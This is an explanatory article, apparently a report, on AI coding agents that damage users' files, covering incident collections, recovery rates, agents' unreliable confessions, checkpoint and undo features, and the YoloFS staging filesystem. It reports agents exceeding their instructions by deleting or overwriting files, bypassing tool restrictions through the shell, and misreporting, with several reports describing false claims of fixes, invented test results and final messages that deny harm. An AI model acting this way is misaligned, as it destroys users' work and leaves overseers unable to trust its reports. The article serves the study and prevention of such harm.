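| Starts again from the original project | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Starting again solved the most tasks with both pairs of models. With Claude it was also much cheaper than continuing with the full history, which the strong, expensive model has to process again at every step. With GPT it cost 15 cents more per task. Ganz and colleagues calculated the figures for restarts by adding the cost of the abandoned work to existing runs in which the strong model had worked alone.

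The last two rows suggest that the weak model's edits alone lowered success by about seven points with Claude and four with GPT. The much larger losses in SWE-Residual may arise because Li and colleagues selected failed work and did not tell the new agent that anyone had worked on the task.

When the original state is available and a weaker model made the changes, starting again is usually better. The user should set the old attempt aside first. `git stash -u` stores uncommitted edits and new files and returns the project to its last commit, whereas `git reset --hard` would erase the edits. The stash also removes any uncommitted work of the user's own, which they then have to restore separately.

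Restarting works only if the whole system can be restored to an earlier state. In the benchmarks, this means using a fresh copy of the project or machine. If the librarian with the half-renamed column cannot return the database and the files to the same point, editing the last five files is safer.

Repair also makes sense when a stronger model did the earlier work. The weak Claude model solved 65.6% of tasks when it continued from the strong model's edits and history, compared with 54.6% when it worked alone.

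An agent that repairs a failed agent's work needs to know what failed and how to check it. In Handoff Debt, records of the earlier run raised success most when the first agent had already seen a test fail and tried to correct the code. If the user has only the first agent's claim that the work is complete, the user should ask the new agent to test each requirement, including any the first agent never addressed. Some experimental systems both restore the environment and pass on a short lesson from the failed attempt.

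## How often damage happens, who notices, and how much is recovered

There is no reliable figure for how many agent sessions end with lost or damaged files. Researchers have collected public reports of damage, mostly from bug trackers and the press. These reports are good evidence of the kinds of damage that happen, but weaker evidence of how often users notice it and get their data back. They can't show how likely damage is in any one session.

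### 290 reports of agents misusing files

The most detailed figures on recovery come from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 were bug reports on GitHub. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61.

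Harm occurred in 158 of the collection's 290 reports, which are classed as incidents. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 are weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. For example, a report of source files being emptied is an incident, while a report that a command filter misses one way of deleting files is a weakness if the user has lost nothing.

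Zhong and colleagues read 100 reports themselves to define the labels, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output by hand. They then described the effects of the 207 incidents and exploits:

| | Share of reports that give this detail |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm occurred | outside the project 42% |
| How the agent reacted | carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
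| When the user noticed | immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | easy 31%, laborious 29%, part of the data lost for good 17%, all of it lost 23% |

Each row excludes reports in which the detail is unknown, so the rows cover different numbers of reports.

Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, although the best-known cases are deletions. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, replaced real data with generated data, or cut files to zero bytes. Overwriting can be harder to spot than a deletion because the file is still there under its usual name.

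Harm outside the project affected system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets such as passwords (13%). In one report, an agent installing an MCP server, a program that gives agents extra tools, corrupted a settings file and then deleted it. The user lost the configuration and tokens for every server in that file. Another agent tried to fix a missing header file and removed all the programs the user needed to build software.

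### Who notices

In most reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Zhong and colleagues say the agents in the 11% group lied, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there or by inventing test results or recovery steps. The reports show that the statements were false, but not that any agent intended to deceive.

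The 83% of users who noticed immediately are probably not typical, because people cannot report damage they have not seen. Zhong and colleagues know of users who never noticed only because security researchers reported those cases, most of which involved stolen login credentials. Nobody has a similar reason to look for missing functions in other people's projects, so deleted code can go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the error messages disappear too.

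### How much users recovered

About 60% of users whose outcome is known could recover everything. Roughly half of them could do so easily, for instance with `git checkout`, while the others needed substantial work, such as restoring a backup. The other 40% of users lost something permanently. Typical partial losses were uncommitted edits, and typical total losses were personal files without a backup. Leaked credentials also count as permanent losses, because nobody can make them secret again.

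The unknown outcomes could change this picture considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 207 reports stated the outcome and 40 of those described a permanent loss. The share of permanent losses among all 207 could then be anywhere from 19%, if all the other users recovered everything, to 71%, if none of them did.

The sample probably also makes losses look more permanent than they usually are. Users who quickly restore a file have less reason to file a bug report than users who lose years of photos. People also tend to write on the day of the loss, before they know what they can recover. PocketOS's founder published his account while his recent data was still missing, and Railway recovered it soon afterwards. However, damage that nobody notices stays unrepaired, and the backups that could have fixed it eventually expire.

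### The model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues also assigned causes to all 290 reports. The harness contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. The numbers overlap because a loss often has several causes. For example, the model might write a wrong command that the harness doesn't block, after the user has turned off approval prompts.

In 130 reports, the model did something the user did not intend. In 76 of these it pursued a different goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it did more than the user asked, as when an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. Incorrect use of a tool, such as a badly quoted path, contributed to 27. Separately, the model failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. In 28 of those, the instruction had been lost during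 a long session, a problem that a better model alone would not fix. Attackers' hidden instructions contributed to only 21 reports.

Most of the harness failures involved guardrails that failed. In 77 reports, agents could bypass restrictions on the built-in tools by using the shell. Overly strict rules can also lead to damage, because users switch them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. On the user's side, 80 reports involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do.

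More of the 290 reports involve the harness than the model, but this does not mean that harnesses cause more lost files. Almost half of the reports describe exploits or weaknesses, and people who file such reports are usually pointing out a flaw in the product. Zhong and colleagues also use the study to argue for a filesystem they built to address the limits of existing harnesses.

### Data loss in other collections

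Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Users lost data in 170 of these failures (31%). Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical severity. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session, damaging 23 days of development work.

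They also counted 86 issues in which agents claimed to have done something without evidence that they had. One agent said it had reverted its changes to a configuration file and that git showed no differences, but the changes were still there. A false claim like this can do further damage, because a user who believes it will not restore the file.

More than 65% of the 547 failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. This may be because these tasks require the agent to change files and settings, but they may also be the tasks people most often give agents. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their figures do not show which task is riskiest.

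Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked their incidents more thoroughly in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They built ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents that collects incident reports and rebuilds some of the incidents as tests. For its catalogue, they compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available, corrected 76, and found that the sources contradicted another two. In one of those two, an AI agent had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The researchers kept 199 incidents, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action the agent chose had caused harm or helped an attacker.

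Many of the 199 cases were researchers' demonstrations or came from AI companies' own tests. Only 72 caused harm in ordinary use. Of these, 32 involved data loss, the most common harm, and 62 involved no attacker. In 23 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or database.

The number of incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Some of the growth is not harm to users, since 28 of the 90 incidents without an attacker did not cause harm in ordinary use. Nearly all of those 28 came from AI companies' evaluations.

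The following collections give figures for data loss. The last is a vendor's count.

| Collection | Cases | Data loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 207 incidents and exploits | 39% involve deletion and 44% overwriting, where known | 60%, where known |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 GitHub issues | 170 cases | no figure |
| Wang and colleagues | 72 incidents with harm in ordinary use | 32 cases | no figure |
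| Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* | 188 cases without an attacker | 65 deletions | no figure |

The shares of data loss differ mainly because the collections include different kinds of cases. Zhong and colleagues looked only for misuse of files, so almost every case involves a file that an agent changed, deleted or exposed. Al Hasan and Biswas also included insecure code, ignored instructions and wasted money. In one of their cases, an agent rented an oversized database, which cost the user $2,400 over six months.

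Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security products. They used Claude to sort 7,246 records and then reviewed the results by hand. Besides the 65 deletions, they count 23 "silent integrity failures", such as invented records that pass for real data. Their categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and they do not explain the difference. In May 2026 they also wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost recent data, although its founder had announced the recovery a month earlier. Their numbers are mainly useful as evidence that others searching the same public sources also find many deletions.

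The share of recorded incidents that involve actual harm depends on what a collection counts as an incident. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found 602 candidates and kept 487 records after merging duplicates. In 184 of these, a real person or organization suffered a consequence, which they call realized harm. The others are mostly demonstrations of what could happen. Realized harm occurred in 87 of the 92 records of failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 records of researchers' disclosures and demonstrations.

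Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involve realized harm. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%, so the mix of sources largely determines the result. Kumar and colleagues do not analyze whether the damage was reversible because their sources rarely establish it, so the registry cannot be used to confirm Zhong and colleagues' recovery figures. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

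### Why there is no rate per session

Calculating the risk that a session causes damage requires the number of sessions that caused damage and the total number of sessions. The collections include an incomplete count of damaging sessions and no total. Without both numbers, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that deletions of users' files are extremely rare.

Of the 16,586 GitHub issues, 547, or about 3%, are about safety failures. This is not the rate at which agents fail, because people open an issue when they have a problem or a request, and millions of uneventful sessions are never recorded there.

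Reports can increase without the risk per session increasing. Incidents without an attacker rose almost sixfold in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, but if the number of sessions grew as much, the risk per session would be unchanged. Press attention can also increase reporting. The monthly number of failure labels that Al Hasan and Biswas assigned rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, when the Replit and Gemini CLI cases became known. More people may have run into trouble that month, or more may have thought it worth reporting.

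Claude Code accounts for more of Zhong and colleagues' reports than any other tool, but this does not make it the most dangerous. A popular product with a busy public issue tracker will produce more reports than an equally risky one whose users complain to customer support. Companies may also keep quiet about their losses. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that many do, although they write for a security company, which has an interest in that conclusion.

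Adding the collections together would count some events more than once. The Replit deletion is in both Wang and colleagues' catalogue and the Agent Incident Registry. Zhong and colleagues drew on Claude Code's issue tracker, as did Al Hasan and Biswas. Even within a single search, Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 of their 602 candidates with others that described the same event.

Experiments can measure how often damage happens, but only in the situations they set up. Wang and colleagues recreated 96 of their incidents on simulated systems and ran five models on them. In the Replit scenario, the agent has to fix a broken search page during a code freeze. The project's automatic tests use the production database, so running them to check the fix wipes 1,206 records. The control version differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the production records in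 about half of the sessions without this change, and no records were lost in the 15 control sessions.

Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of control sessions. These rates apply to sessions that contain a trap. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often such traps occur:

risk per session = share of sessions with a trap × share of those in which the agent falls into it

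If one session in 1,000 contained a trap and the agent fell into a quarter of them, one session in 4,000 would cause damage. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented because nobody has measured how often traps occur. The one-quarter figure is also uncertain outside a laboratory, since a user might interrupt the agent or refuse to approve the command.

### What an agent's confession is worth

After a loss, many users ask the agent why it did what it did, and the press often quotes the answer as a confession. Users can check some of what the agent writes about its actions. In an issue that Al Hasan and Biswas quote, for example, an agent wrote "I was leaving TODO comments everywhere", which the user could verify by opening the files. But users can't check a stated motive, such as another agent's "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it", and the model can only guess at its motive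 from the text of the session.

Al Hasan and Biswas give the second statement too much weight by using it to explain a failure. In another of their cases, an agent gave a false explanation for a skipped step, saying that it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. The wording of the question may also influence the answer, since a model that gets an angry message about a broken rule is likely to apologize for breaking it.

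Agents' accounts are unreliable too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored the agents' explanations and looked for causes by experiment. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step, changed one thing, and let the same model choose that step again five times. They counted what they had changed as a cause if the harm at least halved and a neutral note did not have the same effect.

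Of the 208 sessions, 118 had at least one identified cause. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the danger (53). In another 42 sessions, the model kept taking the step even after an explicit warning. An agent that writes "I saw the danger and went ahead anyway" may therefore sometimes be right, but the evidence for this comes from the repeated runs, not the agent's statement.

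When an agent confesses "I ignored your rule", users may try to prevent the next accident by stating the rule more forcefully. Wang and colleagues tried this on incidents that the models had repeated in most of their earlier runs, and harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. When they instead added a warning after each tool output, for example that the tests would erase the production database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 sessions. The other four models also improved, but they still caused harm in up to 62% of their sessions.

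After a loss, the agent can still help by listing the commands it ran and the files it changed. The user can check this list against the session log and the disk. The agent's advice about recovery also needs checking, because it may wrongly say that a rollback is impossible, as Replit's agent did.

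## Checkpoints and undo in coding products

After an agent damages a file, the quickest remedy is often the coding product's undo command. Most products save copies of files while the agent works, so the command can help even a user who has never committed anything to git. How much it restores depends on when the product last saved a copy and which files that copy included.

Developers use "checkpoint" for copies of very different things. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 agent systems by what a rollback restores. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the agent's messages, intermediate results and pending steps, but no project files. E2B, which provides isolated cloud machines for agents, saves a machine's whole disk and memory, including running programs, but only when the developer's program triggers the save. Coding products mostly save the files in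 the project folder.

### A log of each edit

One way to support undo is to copy each file just before the agent edits it. The open-source agent OpenDev does this, as Bui explains. Whenever the agent creates, changes or deletes a file with a built-in tool, OpenDev records the type of operation, the file's path, the time and the file's previous content. Undo reverses the latest recorded operation by deleting a file the agent created, restoring the previous content of a file it changed, or recreating a file it deleted.

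OpenDev keeps this log in memory and also writes it to `operations.jsonl`. Undo mainly uses the copy in memory. If OpenDev can't write to the file, it notes the failure and lets the agent continue.

The log in memory holds 50 operations, and OpenDev drops the oldest when the log is full. Bui writes that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so. But an agent that renames a function throughout a large project can easily exceed the limit. If it edits 60 files, one operation each, the user can undo only the last 50 edits, and doing so leaves the project inconsistent, with the function still renamed in the first ten files.

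The log also doesn't record anything the agent did through the shell. OpenDev therefore has a second method, which examines the files themselves regardless of what changed them.

### A shadow git repository

OpenDev's second method uses git without touching the user's own git history. Git lets a program choose the project folder and where to store its history separately, so OpenDev uses the user's project folder but stores the copies in its own repository under `~/.opendev/snapshot/`. Developers call this a shadow repository.

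At every step in which the agent modifies files, OpenDev does the following:

1. It runs `git add .`, which reads the project's files and stores any new content in the shadow repository. Git identifies content by a hash, a code that it computes from the content, so it stores an unchanged file only once.
2. It runs `git write-tree`, which saves a list of all the files and their hashes. This list, called a tree, has a hash of its own.
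3. It writes the tree's hash into the session's records.

When the user types `/undo`, OpenDev lists the files that differ from the saved tree, then runs `git checkout` with the tree's hash for each one. This restores the old version, even if the agent had deleted the file. It doesn't work for files that the agent has created since the snapshot, because the tree contains no version of them. Undo has to delete those files separately, a step that Bui doesn't describe.

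Suppose an agent works on a bakery's website and makes four changes in one step:

| File | What the agent did | Edit log | Shadow repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| `menu.html` | changed it with the editing tool | restores it | restores it |
| `package-lock.json` | ran `npm install`, which rewrote it | has no record | restores it |
| `prices.csv` | deleted it with `rm` | has no record | restores it |
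| `.env`, which git ignores | changed it with `sed -i` | has no record | has no copy |

The baker had never added `prices.csv` to git, so the project's own repository could not have restored it. The shadow repository can, because `git add .` also picks up untracked files. It skips files listed in the project's `.gitignore` because OpenDev copies that list, mainly to keep out large files that can be regenerated. But programmers also list password files and local databases there, so Bui's claim that the snapshots make all filesystem changes reversible is too broad.

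OpenDev keeps the shadow repository small by regularly deleting unreferenced content that is more than seven days old. No branch points to the saved trees, so they probably last about a week.

### Seven products compared

Products differ in when they save copies of files and how long they keep them. The table follows the makers' documentation as of the date in each row. The sources are help pages by Anthropic and Cursor, Cline's *Checkpoints*, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, which covers the general-purpose agent Hermes. The Codex row relies on *Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of the log where OpenAI's developers describe their changes to the program. A blank means the answer is not clear from the documentation.

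| Product | When it makes a checkpoint | What the checkpoint covers | Changes made by shell commands | How long it lasts | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sept. 22, 2026) | before each user prompt | files that the agent changes with its editing tools | no | the latest 100 in a session, for about 30 days | no |
| Cursor (Nov. 15, 2026) | before significant changes | all modified files | | | no |
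| Cline (May 30, 2026) | after each file edit or command | all project files | yes | no default limit | no |
| Hermes (Nov. 11, 2026) | before file edits and some commands, if the user has turned checkpoints on | project files up to 10 MB each, with exceptions | partly | the latest 20 per project, until seven days after the last use | no |
| Gemini CLI (Aug. 14, 2026) | before file edits, if the user has turned checkpoints on | all project files | partly | | no |
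| Codex (Apr. 27, 2026) | never, because OpenAI removed the feature | | | | |
| Replit (Aug. 24, 2026) | at milestones that the agent chooses | project files, installed packages, settings, database | yes | | the development database, if the user selects it |

In the last column, "no" refers to a database that runs as a separate program. Some small apps keep their database in one file inside the project, and a checkpoint may include that file if git doesn't ignore it and it isn't too large.

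Gemini CLI can undo some shell changes but not others, depending on when it took a snapshot. Google says that file tools such as `write_file` and `replace` trigger snapshots, and doesn't list shell commands as triggers. Each snapshot covers the whole project, so restoring one also reverses changes that later shell commands made to project files. But if the agent has run only shell commands in a session, such as the `move` that preceded Anuraag Gupta's loss, there may be no snapshot to restore.

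Hermes also makes a checkpoint before commands that it recognizes as destructive, including `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git reset`. Like blocking commands by their wording, this misses deletions made by a Python script. Hermes makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn (one user message and everything the agent does in response). If the agent writes a report at the start of a turn and deletes it by mistake later in that turn, the checkpoint can't bring the report back because it dates from before the report existed.

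Hermes and Gemini CLI both leave checkpoints off by default. Nous Research's reasons for Hermes are that most users never use `/rollback` and that the stored copies take up considerable space over time. That is reasonable for most sessions, but users can't create a missing checkpoint after an accident.

Replit's checkpoints cover the most, but the agent creates them when it finishes a feature or reaches a stable state, not before each edit, so a rollback may also discard good work. A rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options. If a task changed both the code and the database's structure, a user who overlooks this option gets the old code with the new database structure. When Jason Lemkin recovered his data in July 2025, Replit's rollback restored the code and the database in one step.

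Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions that matter in long sessions. Restoring a checkpoint in Claude Code usually doesn't undo a sub-agent's edits, even those made with the ordinary editing tools, so the user has to reverse them with git. Claude Code also skips linked files, where two or more paths lead to the same content. The package manager pnpm links many of a project's files this way. Claude Code then warns that it has skipped some files, which keep their current contents.

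GitHub says that Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, takes a snapshot of the workspace at every prompt, before it does anything else.

### Codex without undo

Codex used to have an undo command. In *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's source code, the OpenAI developer jif-oai describes the original design, which saved the project as a "ghost commit". This was a real commit in the user's repository, but no branch pointed to it, so it didn't appear in the project's history. The command was experimental but on by default, and Codex made a snapshot every turn, according to a feature list that OpenAI later edited in *chore: drop undo from the docs*.

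On April 27, 2026, the developer pakrym-oai removed the ghost commits. The /undo command remained, but it only told the user that undo was unavailable. The log entry gives no reason for the removal. After the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user asked for the command back in a post on OpenAI's forum, */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*.

Codex therefore seems to have had no undo of its own in July 2026, when users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported deleted files. The old undo command would not have restored Matt Shumer's home folder, because a ghost commit covered only the project's repository. It could have helped users who lost uncommitted edits inside a project, unless the agent had also deleted the `.git` folder, which held the ghost commits.

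### What project checkpoints leave out

Cline says checkpoints reduce the cost of a mistake to "nearly zero" and recommends them as a safety net for auto-approve, the mode in which the agent acts without asking. That is fair for bad edits to project files, but an agent on auto-approve also runs commands, which can change things that no project checkpoint contains. Wu and colleagues note that checkpoints of this kind generally leave out the memory of running programs, active services, software installed on the system and files outside the workspace.

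Checkpoints made with `git add .` miss outside files because the command covers only the folder where it runs and its subfolders. Running the agent from a higher folder doesn't solve this. Hermes refuses to make checkpoints of the home folder or any folder that contains it, and skips folders with more than 50,000 files. An edit log can include outside files because it records the path of each edited file, wherever that file is, but it covers only edits made through the built-in tools.

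Excluding files can also leave the project inconsistent after a restore. When the agent in the bakery's project ran `npm install`, it changed `package-lock.json`, which lists the exact package versions, and `node_modules`, the folder that contains the packages. Git usually ignores that folder because it is large and npm can download it again. A rollback with OpenDev therefore restores the old list but leaves the new packages in place. The website may work on the baker's computer but fail on one that installs only the listed packages. The command `npm ci` repairs this by deleting the folder and installing the listed versions. Programs that the agent installed elsewhere on the system stay there until someone removes them.

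Running programs also continue after a rollback, so a web server may still be using code it loaded beforehand. Some development tools undo part of the rollback. For example, an agent might start a program that rebuilds `styles.css` whenever a source file changes. When the user restores the project, the program detects the changed files and builds the stylesheet again, perhaps with settings it read before the rollback. The user has to stop such programs before the rollback and restart them afterwards.

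Some project files can be missing from a checkpoint. If a project contains a second git repository in one of its folders, git stores only a reference to that repository's latest commit, so the snapshot leaves out any uncommitted work there. Hermes marks these checkpoints in its list and blocks whole-project restores from them, which is safer than reporting success after an incomplete restore. It also makes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container better protects the rest of the computer, but the user can't use `/rollback` on the agent's work.

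A checkpoint can also fail without anyone noticing. If Hermes can't make one, the agent's tool still runs. If git isn't installed, Hermes turns checkpoints off without a message. Stopping the agent whenever a checkpoint fails would annoy users, but continuing means the most recent checkpoint may be older than they think. They can check by typing `/rollback`, which lists the checkpoints with their times.

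### Where the copies are stored

OpenDev, Hermes and Gemini CLI store their shadow repositories in hidden folders inside the user's home folder, so the repositories survive if the agent deletes the whole project, including the project's `.git` folder. However, `rm -rf ~` deletes everything in the home folder, including the shadow repositories.

A sandbox that lets the agent's commands write only to the project folder protects the checkpoint copies. Turning the sandbox off, for example by choosing full access, exposes both the user's files and the checkpoints.

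Moving a project can also separate it from its checkpoints, because Hermes identifies each project by a code it computes from the folder's full path. If an agent renames the folder, Hermes would treat it as a new project with no checkpoints. The old checkpoints stay in the store under the old path. The automatic seven-day cleanup doesn't remove them, because it skips projects whose folders Hermes can't find. The user can delete them with `hermes checkpoints prune`.

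### Restoring the conversation

A rollback restores the files, but the agent's prompt may still contain the whole conversation, including messages in which the agent reports the edits that were undone. An agent that continues from that conversation may assume that a function exists when the rollback has removed it.

Products differ in what happens to the conversation when a user restores a checkpoint. Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Cline suggests keeping the conversation if the discussion was useful and only the code was wrong, since the agent can then try another approach without the user explaining everything again. Cursor leaves the messages in place. Hermes removes the latest turn from the conversation when it restores the project. Gemini CLI restores the conversation from the time of the checkpoint and proposes the original file edit again,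 so the user can run it, change it or ignore it.

The command names are confusing for people who use more than one product. `/undo` restores files in OpenDev and Copilot CLI, but in Hermes it only rewinds the conversation, and the user needs `/rollback` to restore files. When checkpoints are on, Hermes lists the files that changed during the undone turns to remind the user that they haven't been restored. When checkpoints are off, it prints no reminder, and the user may believe the files have been restored.

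### When a restore fails

The evidence that undo sometimes fails comes mostly from individual posts on Cursor's forum, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, a user of version 1.4.5 reported in August 2025 that a restore could not be reversed, although the confirmation window read "you can always undo this later". A user who picks the wrong checkpoint would then lose all the good changes made after it. Hermes avoids this by taking a snapshot just before each restore. Replit lets users move forward again to a later checkpoint, at least until they make new changes.

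Another user complained in *First class support for temporary changes* that Cursor's restore was unreliable "50% of the time" and sometimes reversed only some of the changes, especially in files the user had also edited by hand. The percentage is clearly a figure of speech. A plausible cause of the problem is that checkpoints tracked only the agent's changes and not manual ones, as Cursor's documentation warned in July 2025. If a file contains both, the checkpoint may have no version that matches what the user remembers. This user found it more reliable to commit everything before a conversation and again after each step.

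Sometimes the restore button is missing. A user who posted *Restore Checkpoint not an option* in spring 2026 learned that Cursor does not show it for agents that run in the cloud or in the background. Claude Code hides the options for restoring code if the selected checkpoint has no recorded edits. This can be a useful warning that any changes since then were made another way, such as through the shell. If Claude Code has deleted the saved copies because of their age, a restore can end with the message "No files were restored."

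Users may also blame checkpoints for losses that had another cause. One Cursor user reported that the editor had run `git stash` and `git reset HEAD` during a session and that all uncommitted changes were gone. The reply in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* attributes this to an apparent bug in an internal operation, since Cursor's checkpoints don't use git. It adds that the changes should still be in the stash and recoverable with `git stash pop`. The user could easily have lost them by assuming they were already gone and starting again.

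### Undo that reverts someone else's work

A restore that works as designed can still destroy work unrelated to the mistake. Suppose one agent edits `login.py` while another edits `search.py` in the same project, and the user then rolls back the first agent's work. If the product restores the whole project, `search.py` returns to its old version too. According to Google's documentation, `/restore` reverts all files in the project to the snapshot. OpenDev's comparison has the same effect because it finds every file that differs from the saved tree, whoever changed it.

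An edit log is safer in this situation. Claude Code normally restores only files that the current session has edited, so it would leave the second agent's `search.py` unchanged. But if both agents had edited `login.py`, restoring the first agent's earlier copy would also erase the second agent's changes to it. Anthropic notes that a checkpoint can include changes from other sessions when they affect the same files.

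Undo can also delete new files. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, an outside description of Codex's source code, the former undo command removed untracked files that had appeared since the snapshot. This cleaned up after the agent, but it would also have deleted notes the user had just saved in the project folder, or a file that a second agent had created.

Hermes uses a more careful method. It records the hash of every file the agent writes with its file tools and checks each file against that record during a rollback. If the contents no longer match, Hermes treats the file as edited by the user, leaves it unchanged and lists it in the output. The `--all` option restores those files too.

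This protects the user's edits but makes shell changes harder to reverse. If the agent changes `config.py` with `sed -i`, the record contains no matching hash, so under the documented rule Hermes would treat the change as the user's and skip the file. The user can still restore the old version from the checkpoint by naming the file. Using `--all` would also restore it, but would overwrite the user's own edits. If Hermes has no record of any writes in the project, it automatically restores everything, including files the user edited.

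The record separates the agent's edits from the user's, but it might not separate the edits of two Hermes sessions in the same folder. Nous Research recommends giving each session its own git worktree, which is a separate working folder for the same repository with its own branch. Rolling back one folder then leaves the other agent's files unchanged. If agents do share a folder, the user can see which files would be affected before restoring, with `/rollback diff` in Hermes or the Compare button in Cline. In the example, the list would include `search.py`, and the user could restore only `login.py`.

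## Experimental systems that restore the agent's whole workspace

The undo commands in coding products miss many changes an agent makes through the shell, and some rollbacks leave the agent's conversation no longer matching the files. Four research systems close some of these gaps. One stages every file change until the user accepts it, two restore the agent's files and conversation together, and another also restores running programs. The systems' developers ran most of the tests themselves.

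### Holding changes back from the real files

Zhong and colleagues collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files and built YoloFS in response. YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores files and finds them by name, and it runs on top of the computer's ordinary filesystem. The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent run commands without approving them.

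Every command the agent runs accesses the disk through YoloFS. When a command writes, deletes or renames a file, the change appears to take effect, but the real file stays as it was. This works for `rm`, a Python script or a compiled program, because they all go through the filesystem. It also covers files outside the project and files that git ignores.

At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, discard them, or leave them staged and decide later. Committing here means applying the changes to the real files, not making a git commit. The agent cannot commit or discard its own changes.

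Staging cannot undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens files in their home folder. The prompt shows the file and the operation, and the user can answer for that request only or set a lasting rule for that file or folder. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

### A deletion and a rename

Suppose a choir keeps `notes.txt` and a 2 GB recording, `take3.wav`, in one folder. An agent runs a tidying script that deletes the notes and renames the recording to `concert.wav`.

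YoloFS keeps a map of every path the agent has changed. The map records where each path's content now comes from: a real file, a changed copy in YoloFS's own store, or nowhere.

| Path | On the real disk | In the map | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | the notes | nowhere | no file |
| `take3.wav` | the recording | nowhere | no file |
| `concert.wav` | no file | the real `take3.wav` | the recording |

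YoloFS copies neither file. OverlayFS, a filesystem built into Linux that some developers use to stage agents' changes, keeps changed files in a separate layer, so by default it would copy all 2 GB of the recording to rename it.

If the user commits, YoloFS deletes the real `notes.txt` and renames the real `take3.wav`. If the user discards the changes, YoloFS throws away the map, and both files are still on disk under their old names. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a single decision about the whole batch, so a user who wants the rename but not the deletion would need to have the agent restore `notes.txt` before committing.

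The same method would have protected the Cursor user whose 883 photos were all renamed to the same name. The review would have listed one renamed photo and 882 deleted ones, with every original still on the disk. However, YoloFS runs only on Linux, and that user had a Mac.

YoloFS also writes each change to a journal on disk so it can rebuild the map after a crash. Zhong and colleagues do not explain what happens if the computer crashes during a commit, when YoloFS is changing the real files. A crash then might leave only some of the changes applied.

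### Letting the agent undo its own commands

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The choir's agent would get a list with one deletion and one rename.

If the deletion looks wrong, the agent can return to the snapshot taken before the script ran. YoloFS then rebuilds the earlier map from the journal, and the notes reappear. A snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so taking one adds little overhead. If a later command changes a staged file again, YoloFS stores the new version separately and keeps the old one.

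Returning to a snapshot does not erase the steps that came after it. The agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake, and the user can inspect the abandoned changes.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden harm. For example, a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes) deletes source files, and a data migration empties the data files. In three tasks, the agent can predict the damage by reading a single script. In the others, the cause is in a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source code.

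Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted these tasks with and without YoloFS, and was not told to look for damage. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took the program apart before running it and asked the user what to do. Codex asked in all 11 cases whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but its prompt showed only the command, not the hidden effects.

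With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In one, a packaging command deleted the source folder, README and license. The agent immediately went back to the previous snapshot, then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

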